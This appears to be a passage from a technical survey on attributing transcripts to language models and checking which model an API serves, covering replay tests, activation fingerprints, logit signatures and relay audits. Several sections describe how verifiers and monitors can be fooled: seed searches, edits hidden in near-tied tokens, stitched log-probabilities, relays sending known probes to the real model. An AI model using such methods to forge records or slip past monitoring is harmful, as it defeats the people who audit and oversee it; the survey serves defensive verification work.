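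For example, suppose that 1% of the conversations M didn't write come from a look-alike whose turns pass 95% of the time, the same rate as M's. Turns in the other conversations pass about 1% of the time, so the overall false positive rate is still 2%. After two accepted turns, the likelihood ratio is about 99, far below 2,256. The ratio can never exceed 100, however long the conversation is, because the look-alike passes as often as M does.

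A thousand turns from ten conversations are closer to ten samples than to a thousand, so a checker should score each conversation as a whole and count it as one sample when measuring the test's errors.

### Thresholds and the cost of answering "unknown"

To hold the false positive rate at 1%, a checker collects texts that M didn't write, scores them, and sets the threshold so that only 1% score above it. The checker then scores a separate set of M's own texts to see how many the test accepts. The collection of texts M didn't write has to be large, because a test that wrongly accepts none of n such texts could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 such texts with no false positives, and a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

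The collection must also resemble the disputed text. When Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Carbon to tell human writing from AI writing, it wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, or 0.01%. It flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles published after the model's release. Some of the flagged articles may be AI-written, since only another detector had labeled them human, but the error rate may well have risen many times over. For a claim about Claude, the collection should include text from models like Kimi K3. The threshold may then have to be so high that many genuine Claude texts fall below it.

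Another safeguard is to let the classifier answer "unknown source". This loses some correct answers, and it may not catch the sources that matter. The "fits none" check that Ko and colleagues used with ATLAS accepted nearly every text by widely used unlisted models and wrongly rejected up to 30.2% of the texts by models distilled from a listed family. For LIDAR, the test for coding agents, the likelihood ratio for "listed" against "unlisted" works out to only about 5 or 6.

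The same difficulty arises with AI-generated images. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), methods with an "unknown" class avoid overconfident mistakes but focus on classifying known generators correctly.

Withholding low-confidence answers can still be worthwhile when the confidence scores help predict which answers are right. Fable 5.2 named the right human author for 27% of recently published texts, but 87% of its answers were right when it reported at least 25% confidence. Keeping only those answers would leave three quarters of the texts without a name, including roughly a fifth of the texts it had attributed correctly.

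### A test with a guaranteed error rate

A measured error rate applies only to texts like the ones in the sample. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) instead proves upper limits on both kinds of error. Its test needs the probabilities that the named model, A, gives to every possible next token.

1. For each token in the text, compute its surprise, −log p, where p is the probability A gave it. Average these over the text.
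2. At each position, compute the surprise A would expect if it were choosing the token itself. This is the entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible tokens. Average these too.
3. Accept the text as A's if the two averages differ by no more than a threshold t.

If A wrote the text, some tokens are more surprising than expected and others less, and the differences average out. The proof holds even though tokens in a text depend on each other, because each token's expected surprise is calculated given all the tokens before it.

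The error limits depend on the text's length N and on a gap g, the difference between the two averages that a text from another source would be expected to show. In one version of the test, which caps the surprise of very improbable tokens and sets t to half of g, both error rates are at most

2 × exp(−N × g² / 95.4)

With a gap of 1 nat per token (a nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural), 506 tokens are enough for a 1% limit and 726 for a 0.1% limit. Radvand and colleagues describe a gap of roughly that size as common between human and AI writing. The gap between two related models could be much smaller, and at 0.1 nats per token the 1% limit takes about 50,600 tokens.

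The guarantee on false positives covers only sources that have at least this gap. In an invented example, A produces one of three words at each step, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, so its expected surprise is 1.04 nats. Another source uses the first two words half the time each and never uses the third. Its words also have an average surprise of 1.04 nats under A, so the test would accept its texts, and would be more certain to accept longer ones. A forger might exploit this, and Radvand and colleagues leave guarantees against deliberate attacks to future work.

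The experiments used open models and 300-token texts. With the threshold set from data to keep false positives at or below 1%, the test detected 72% to 100% of a model's texts, depending on the model and subject. But the test was distinguishing those texts from human writing, so the results don't show how often it would accept another model's work. A separate test chose among four listed models by comparing average surprise. It missed 10% to 14% of Llama 3's texts when Llama 2 was also a candidate.

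Anthropic's API doesn't provide token probabilities, so an outsider would have to estimate them by sampling the next token repeatedly at every position. Even with 1,000 samples per position, estimating the probabilities lowered the detection rate for Llama 3 on Wikipedia paragraphs from 87% to 50%.

### The argument that attribution is impossible

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that in realistic settings attribution is "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". It uses identification in the limit, a framework E. M. Gold introduced in 1967. In this framework, a learner sees an endless list of one model's outputs and must eventually settle on the right model. Every possible output appears at some point, but an adversary chooses the order.

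| Candidate models | What defines a model | Can the learner always succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | The outputs it can produce | No | Some narrower model may fit everything seen so far |
| Infinitely many | Outputs and their probabilities | No | This includes the case above |
| Finitely many | The outputs it can produce | Yes | A finite set of outputs is enough to settle on the right one |
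| Finitely many | Outputs and their probabilities | No | Two models may produce the same outputs at different rates |

The last case is the new result, and its proof uses two models that output only strings of the letter x, of any length. One outputs a single x with probability 3/8 and the other with probability 5/8. If the adversary lists x, xx, xxx and so on, the list is consistent with both models no matter how long it gets.

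This depends on the adversary hiding how often each output occurs. With 100 normally sampled outputs, a checker could count the single x's, guess the first model if there are fewer than 50, and be wrong less than 1% of the time. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that normal samples could reveal the difference. They also call their setting the most favorable for the defender because the data is unlimited. That seems wrong, because the adversary's ordering removes the only evidence that separates these two models. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool, Anubis, that takes many samples and uses their probabilities under a named model to test whether most of them came from it.

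The theorem is more relevant when someone has picked which outputs to publish, because that person controls the selection much as the adversary does. Even then, the theorem only rules out a method that always ends up with the right answer, so a test with a known error rate can still be useful.

Cebrian and colleagues also count the candidates. Combining known open models with known datasets gives over 30,000 possible fine-tuned variants by 2025, and the number doubles about every six months. Many of these may not exist, but the count is good reason to doubt that any candidate list is complete. Computing power is less of an obstacle for a single transcript. By their own optimistic estimate, the Frontier supercomputer could compute the likelihood of a 100,000-token text under every known model in 1.3 seconds, if someone had all the weights.

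A more practical limit is that no method can reliably separate very similar models from one short message. For two sources that draw each token independently, Radvand and colleagues show that the false positive and false negative rates of any test add up to at least ½ × exp(−N × D), where N is the number of tokens and D measures how different the sources' token probabilities are. If D is 0.01 nats and the text has 100 tokens, the two rates add up to at least 18%.

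### What forensic linguists require

Forensic linguists have long testified about disputed authorship. Their methods assume that each person writes distinctively and consistently enough for comparison, as Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*. In the Unabomber case, twelve fairly ordinary expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", together linked an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski. Consistency is a riskier assumption for a language model, because a system prompt can change its style and its next version may write differently.

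Mikros concludes that attribution methods need empirical validation, clearly described error rates and transparent reporting if US courts are to admit them. He also wants validation to measure errors and bias across populations, and he wants explanations to go beyond a yes-or-no verdict. Results in one language may not carry over to another. In one study he cites, attribution was considerably more accurate in English than in Greek, even though the same authors wrote on the same topics in both languages.

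Radvand and colleagues describe a case in which a university relied on a score alone. A New York court annulled the university's misconduct finding against a student whose work had scored 100% on Turnitin's AI detector, because the university had not considered contrary evidence or given the student a meaningful hearing.

An expert could meet these requirements for a disputed transcript by naming the alternatives tested, describing the texts used to measure the false positive rate, and giving a likelihood ratio for each alternative, including deliberate imitation. An expert who reports a probability that the model wrote the transcript should also state the prior used, because the prior depends on evidence outside the text, such as who supplied the transcript and what records support it.

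## Recomputing a transcript with the model's weights

A checker who has the model's weights can replay a transcript to test it against the model itself instead of comparing its style with other samples. With only the text, a replay can show that the model could plausibly have written an answer. If the record also includes the random seed, a replay can give much stronger evidence that the model wrote it.

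### Scoring a text by its likelihood

The simplest replay computes the surprise (−log p) of each token in the recorded answer, given the recorded context, and averages the results. This average negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, is low when the answer was predictable to the model. The computation is fast because the answer already exists and the model can process it in one pass. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put its speed at typically 3 to 10 times that of generating text.

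To interpret a score, the checker needs to know what scores genuine outputs get. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, gave the same prompts to several open models and measured averages of 0.27 nats per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores also depend on the content of the output. For example, a list of consecutive numbers scores much lower than a list of random ones.

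A score far above the usual range catches crude forgeries, such as text full of words the model would hardly ever choose. The individual token probabilities can also show where a record stops matching the model, unlike a classifier that gives one answer for the whole text. If someone changed the tool result in the bicycle shop transcript from 41 days to 12, the model's refusal would probably become very unlikely, and the replay would show improbable tokens in the refusal.

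But fluent text from another model can score well, because most tokens in competent prose are easy to predict whoever wrote them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone can also choose words that keep the average low.

The average is also a poor way to detect small changes in the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. It raised Llama's average only from 0.50 to 0.56. Scores for single tokens vary so much that the average over a 500-token answer is uncertain by about 0.04, even if the tokens are independent. When they lowered the quantized model's temperature to bring its average back to normal, the accuracy of detection by likelihood fell to near chance.

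### Why a rerun gives a different answer

Running the prompt again and comparing the answers is unreliable even at temperature 0. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Models often run in bf16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

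The order of additions depends on the chip, the software and the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect an answer. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the model picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in the next. The rest of the answer may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes, and in many of its bf16 tests all or nearly all of the answers diverged.

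Engineers who control the whole system can remove this variation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip and identical software, and every output matched to the last bit. The logits still differed slightly between two types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results from a model's linear layers on three types of chip. If a record comes from a system like these, the checker can test whether the two outputs are equal. But most transcripts come from ordinary servers, so the checker has to allow for small numerical differences.

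### How Token-DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference) to tolerate them. At each position, the checker gives the model the recorded tokens so far, works out which token the model would pick next, and measures how close the recorded token came to being picked. Because the model always continues from the recorded text rather than its own, one mismatch doesn't throw off the comparisons that follow.

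The standard version assumes Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM, a popular program for running open models, uses to pick tokens. The program adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each noise value is g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This formula makes each token win with exactly its usual softmax probability. The seed fixes all the noise, so a checker who has it can reconstruct every draw:

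1. Run the recorded context and answer through the trusted model to get the logits ℓᵢ at every position.
2. Use the seed to regenerate the noise gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Compute zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, where T is the temperature. The token with the highest zᵢ is the one the checker expects.
4. Subtract the recorded token's z from the expected token's z. This is the margin, and it is 0 if the two tokens are the same. If the top-k or top-p setting would have excluded the recorded token, the margin is infinite.
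5. Cap each margin at a fixed maximum, so that a few extreme values can't dominate.
6. Average the margins and flag the record if the average exceeds a threshold, which the checker sets using genuine runs.

Here is an invented example with three tokens at temperature 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Probability | Margin if the record shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
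| B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 35% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8% | 2.1 |

Likelihood scoring would favor a record that shows A, the most probable token, but with this seed the model should have written B. Rounding could explain a margin of 0.3, but only rarely. In genuine runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12, and about one in 10,000 had a margin above 1.9.

Choosing the cap in step 5 well reduced the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy by more than a factor of five in some cases. A low cap worked better for quantization, which affects many tokens slightly, and a high cap worked better for rare bugs that affect a few tokens badly.

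### Measured accuracy

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when they replayed genuine runs. Most of these matches are weak evidence, because most tokens are so predictable that they match anyway. With the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's still matched. The useful evidence comes from the minority of positions where more than one token was plausible.

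The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The honest runs came from two types of chip. The FP8 cache in the third row stores the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely.

| What was wrong with the run | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
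| FP8 cache | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The researchers also computed a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, where a false positive is a genuine run that the test flags. By that measure, the AUC for quantization at 300 tokens is 0.977, and detection of the temperature change stays at chance level even with 10,000 tokens.

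The first row is the most relevant to a disputed transcript. It simulates a forger who has a perfect copy of the model but doesn't know the seed, and 100 tokens are enough to detect the forgery almost every time. Text from a different model would probably fit even worse, though the researchers didn't test that. A forger could get more matches by always choosing the most likely token. In the example above, that would match the expected token 57% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary sampling. But the text would then be too predictable for its recorded temperature, which likelihood scoring could reveal.

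These results may not carry over fully to a single conversation, because the researchers drew each batch of tokens at random from many answers.

### When the hardware doesn't match

Replaying a transcript on different hardware or software reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched on every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost all tokens matched when generation and replay each used one H200 chip, but 97% matched when an A100 chip had generated the text and 95% when the text came from Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The choice of parts can depend on other requests in the batch, which may be why this model's match rate varies more.

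The honest Hugging Face runs had an average margin of 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 for 4-bit quantization. A threshold strict enough to catch quantization would also have flagged the honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main results for the model, arguing that users must decide which differences count as harmless.

The wrong seed produced an average margin of 0.27, far above that of any honest setup. Mismatched equipment therefore mostly weakens the evidence about configuration, and a checker can still get good evidence about authorship. When both sides used matching equipment, Token-DiFR reliably detected even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

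### Who chose the seed

All of this assumes that the seed in the record is the one the model used. A forger who has the weights can write an answer first and then search for a seed that produces it. Each random seed produces a given text with a probability equal to the text's likelihood, so the search takes about 1/P(text) attempts on average. At 0.51 nats per token, a typical 30-token answer would take about 4 million attempts, which is feasible because the forger needs to compute the logits only once. A 100-token answer would take about 10²² attempts, too many to be feasible.

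Knowing the real seed also helps a forger edit a genuine answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) explains that the forger can keep the margins small by changing only tokens that were nearly tied with another. Because the edits are limited to those tokens, they are better suited to hiding a code than to reversing the meaning of a refusal. Still, the seed should come from someone other than the record's author, such as a provider that draws it and keeps its own copy.

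Recomputing a transcript at temperature 0 requires no seed because the software adds no noise. If the recorded token has the model's highest score at every position, apart from near ties, the model would have given this answer in this context. It hardly matters whether someone typed the answer by hand, because anyone who ran the model would have got nearly the same text.

### Activation fingerprints

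When the recorded and expected tokens match, Token-DiFR doesn't show how close the original computation was to the checker's. A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before choosing a token, contain much more detail. If the software saves a compressed copy of them during generation, a checker can run the model on the same text and compare its activations with the copy. This copy is called an activation fingerprint, and unlike a fingerprint of style, someone has to save it on purpose.

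*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations from the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding affects small values more. It encodes their positions and values as a 258-byte polynomial, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. The checker recomputes the 128 values and compares them with the saved ones. The record fails if more than 38 have a different exponent (roughly, a different order of magnitude) or if the remaining digits differ too much.

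In tests with various chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When a different model had generated the text, there were at least 125. TOPLOC also detected hidden system prompts, including a short instruction to praise tacos, which caused at least 67 mismatches. It made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues add that TOPLOC's single threshold doesn't work for small deviations such as quantization.

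Their own version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides share. This turns thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances. The checker then measures the distance between the saved and recomputed results. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and it needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

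### Consistency with a model is not generation by it

Activation fingerprints have a serious weakness as evidence of authorship. A forger with the weights can type a confession into the model's turn, run the text through the model and save the activations, which will match perfectly because they are real activations for that text. Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability", as opposed to "generation authenticity". For example, in their results Activation-DiFR was barely better than chance at detecting the wrong seed by the stricter AUC, because the seed affects which token is sampled but not the activations computed before sampling.

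Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in which a provider has a small, cheap model write the answer and uses the large model only to compute the fingerprints. The fingerprints remain useful against a provider that wants to avoid running the large model at all. Running it is no obstacle for a forger who wants to attribute invented text to the model, since one pass over a short transcript takes very little compute.

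A matching fingerprint therefore supports the claims about context and configuration, but it can't establish that the model wrote the text. Likelihood scoring has the same limitation, since a model assigns a probability to any text. Token-DiFR provides better evidence of authorship because it also checks the random choice of each token.

### The ellipse in recorded log-probabilities

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. If a log contains them, a checker can examine their geometry without knowing the prompt. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) shows that each model's outputs lie on an ellipse specific to that model.

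The ellipse comes from the model's last two steps. The model first scales its internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. It then multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix W to get the logits. This multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. A verifier can check an output by reversing the multiplication and testing whether the result has the right length.

Suppose a toy model has two-coordinate vectors of length 1, and W multiplies the first coordinate by 3. Its outputs (x, y) all lie on the ellipse (x/3)² + y² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) passes because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (1.8, 0.9) fails because the sum is 1.17. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so an output from another model is extremely unlikely to pass by chance. In tests on four open models and an earlier version of one of them, the true source's outputs were closer to its ellipse than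 any other model's outputs were, by several orders of magnitude. One position in the text is enough for the check if the log includes the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

The claim that the signature resists forgery depends on how hard it is to find an unknown ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that finding one for a 70-billion-parameter model would require about 34 million outputs, which would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's price. Fitting the ellipse on their 64 processors would then take about 16,000 years, though they stress that this is a rough extrapolation.

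These figures apply only to forgers who don't have the model's parameters. Anyone can read W from an open model's published weights and produce as many passing outputs as they like, so the signature doesn't prevent forgery for the models that outsiders can replay.

Finlayson and colleagues describe how a forger could also fool the test without finding the ellipse, by collecting genuine log-probabilities from unrelated conversations and arranging them so that the top tokens spell out a false sentence. Every position would pass, because the test checks each one separately. A provider could catch this by searching a database of all its past outputs, or by training a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the log-probabilities. A checker with the full weights can more simply run the model on the recorded context and see whether it produces the same log-probabilities.

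Even the narrower claim that nobody can make a new point on the ellipse has an exception. If the final layer adds no constant offset, the ellipse is symmetric about zero, so reversing the sign of every centered logit in a valid point gives another valid point. In the toy model, (−1.8, −0.8) passes for this reason. The reversed logits make the least likely token the most likely, so they are useless for writing a readable transcript, but they pass the test despite being easy to forge.

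The follow-up paper *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) states that the earlier work showed only that the parameters are hard to forge, and that whether someone can forge individual outputs remains an open question. It proposes a signature based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens, and proves that reconstructing parameters with the same set of possible rankings is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Whether someone can forge individual outputs is an open question for this signature too.

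The ranking signature is also fragile. One small training update made every full ranking tested impossible for the updated model. Lower numerical precision also changes the signature, so a genuine log from a quantized copy would fail. In one test, distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its chat version required ranking the top 2,481 tokens, and few transcripts are likely to contain rankings that long.

### What a replay requires

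| Check | Part of the model needed | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | All weights | Text and exact context |
| Token-DiFR | All weights | Text, exact context, settings and seed (no seed at temperature 0) |
| Activation fingerprints | All weights | Text, exact context and fingerprints saved during generation |
| Ellipse signature | Final layer | Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary |

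The exact context is probably the hardest item to get. It includes hidden system prompts, tool descriptions and the markers that separate turns. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B, two diverged from the reference, apparently partly because they used an older chat template and system prompt. Hidden reasoning is also part of the context, so a checker can't properly replay the final answer without it. If a caller prefilled part of the answer, the checker should leave those tokens out of the score because the model didn't choose them.

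The settings must include the sampling method. Hugging Face's software uses the seed differently from vLLM, so the same seed can produce different text. According to *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), some software skips the random draw when one token is nearly certain, which shifts the random numbers for every later token. Many services also use speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to replay speculative decoding that requires the server to record how it chose each token, but they haven't tested it.

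### Closed and retired models

Outsiders who ask the developer of a closed model to replay a transcript have to trust the answer, and the developer may have an interest in denying an embarrassing output. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that developers could give their model's ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then check log-probabilities without having the rest of the model. This would help with few current transcripts, because APIs now rarely provide log-probabilities.

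A provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes one in which the provider commits in advance to the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule.

Retiring a model hinders replay less than it hinders tests that query the live model. Anyone with a copy of an open model can replay an old transcript years later. For a closed model, replay is possible only if the developer has kept the weights, software and hidden prompts used in the original conversation.

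## Testing which model an API was serving

An honest evaluator can have a genuine log that names the wrong model, because the service may have sent the requests to a cheaper one. Relays, which are third-party services that forward requests to a model and return its answers, make this easy because they can change anything that passes through them, including the model name in the response. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays that don't disclose where they send requests, and 187 research papers that had used them.

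The evaluator can test a service by sending it new queries and comparing its answers with those of a trusted reference, usually the developer's own API. The result applies only to the requests in the test. A relay chooses where to send each request, so it can switch models overnight, at busy times or for one request in five. A test in December is therefore weak evidence about a log from June.

### Probe questions and a classifier

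Asking a model "what model are you?" is an unreliable test. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open models that misidentified themselves. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B gave its developer as DeepMind. A relay's operator can also set the answer in a hidden system prompt.

LLMmap uses questions that different models should answer differently, and that the same model should answer similarly whatever its system prompt and sampling settings. The answers don't have to be true. For example, models often make up a figure when asked "What's the size of your training set?", but the figure differs between models. A question that separates few models by itself can still help when combined with others.

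A classifier then uses all the answers together to predict which model wrote them. With eight questions, it identified the correct model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. Another version of LLMmap turns the answers into a list of numbers that a checker can store and compare with lists from later answers, which lets it handle models outside its training set. But a relay can learn to recognize a fixed set of questions and send only those to the real model.

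### Comparing whole outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dispense with the list of candidates. They collect completions of the same prompts from the API and the reference, then test whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is large when completions from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble completions from the other source:

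MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are reference completions, z and z′ are API completions of the same prompt, E is an average over pairs, and k is a similarity score. The best score they tried counts the positions where two completions have the same token.

In an invented example, the reference completions are "the red bike" and "the red car", and the API completions are "the blue car" and "a blue car". The two reference completions match in two positions, as do the two API completions. Pairs with one completion from each source match in one position on average. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

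To judge whether 2 is large, the test shuffles the completions between the two groups and recalculates. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as high, and a low p-value is evidence of a real difference. These four completions can be split into pairs in only three ways, and the other two both give −1, so the p-value is 1/3, which is far too high to support an accusation.

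Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten completions each and set the test to flag an unaltered model 5% of the time. The test's median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of open models. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but only 76% of swaps between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Ranking the API's answers

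*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires a local copy of the claimed model, so the test works only for open models.

1. Send the API an ordinary prompt once, and generate 100 answers to the same prompt with the local copy.
2. Score every answer. For each token, find its position when the local model orders its vocabulary from most to least likely, take the logarithm of that position, and average over the answer.
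3. Calculate r, the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat for 100 prompts and test whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the claimed model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere. A different model may favor tokens that the local copy ranks low, which pushes r towards 1. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

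ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of prompts and the rᵢ are in increasing order. With four prompts, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 API calls. The table shows each test's power, averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. Both tests had a target false alarm rate of 5%, so power near 5% means a test detected almost nothing.

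| What the API did | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Served a 4-bit version | 39–64% | 21–63% |
| Served an 8-bit version | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Added a hidden prompt to bypass safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences. On a live Mistral endpoint, the MMD test raised an alarm every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers restored the space, its alarm rate fell to 21%. The rank test's alarm rate was 19%.

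### Identification from one-word answers

When language models are asked to choose at random, they favor certain answers, and these differ from model to model. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such preferences to identify models, collecting 326,047 answers from 165 models to ten short requests, such as naming a color or flipping a coin, each in four languages.

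Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare two models' answers to each of these 40 prompts. The divergence is 0 if one model gives each answer as often as the other does, and 1 if they have no answers in common. He averages the results and accepts a claimed identity if the average is below a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts another one.

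| Prompts used | Approximate queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

At an error rate of 7.3%, a pass is about 13 times as likely if the API is serving the named model as if it is serving a random other model from the collection. The ratio is probably lower when the other model is a close relative. Accuracy also falls when the reference comes from a different provider of the same model, with the AUC dropping from 0.971 to 0.880.

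Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be turned off, because their answers don't come directly from a single prediction. This exclusion seriously limits testing of current models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to turn off reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra's API rejected the setting and Claude Opus 5 reasoned anyway.

Several later studies build on the same idea. *Forty Questions* (2026) compares a model's one-word answers to prompts like "Name a villain" with the typical answers of 94 models. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identifies the source of a single list of 294 integers with 92.72% accuracy, though only among 51 listed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five multiple-choice prompts and 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced. The test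 gives a p-value for the whole service. For some models, even a small change in settings can make the right model fail the test.

### What the tests miss

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well various tests detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model and tries to hide it.

| Test | Complete swap to another model | Quantized version | Occasional substitution or other evasion |
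|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | Usually detects it | 49–52% accuracy, where guessing gets 50% | Not measured |
| Asking the model's name | Can detect another model family | Misses it | A hidden prompt can dictate the name |
| Model Equality Testing | Not measured | Weak, especially on smaller models | No better than chance when 20% of answers came from the 8-bit version |
| Benchmark scores | Can detect a clearly weaker model | Scores are nearly the same | The provider can send known questions to the real model |
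| Exact match at temperature 0 | Unusable, since no API answer matched the local copy exactly | Unusable | Unusable |
| Log-probabilities | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | The provider can withhold them |

Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

Studies disagree about how well Model Equality Testing detects quantization. Gao and colleagues found that it detected 8-bit versions well, but Cai and colleagues found that on smaller models it detected them less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. The results from Zhu and colleagues are closer to Cai's. The test's detection rate may depend heavily on the model and the sample size, so a checker should measure it on the model in question before treating a pass as evidence against quantization.

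Log-probabilities help because they show how strongly the model favored a token, which can change even when the chosen token doesn't. Cai and colleagues consider them the best software-based evidence, but not accurate enough, because the values also shift slightly with hardware and software. Four of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025 returned no log-probabilities.

Testers can detect changes in the model behind an API by comparing its current output with its earlier output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.915 for distinguishing altered models from unaltered ones this way, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing.

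### Audits of resold and hosted models

| Audit | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three relays, late 2025 | 11 matched the wrong model, and 3 more were unusually far from the official one |
| Bruckner | 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, July 2026 | 10 pairs differed by more than some pairs of different models do |
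| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 9 differed from the official API on at least one model |

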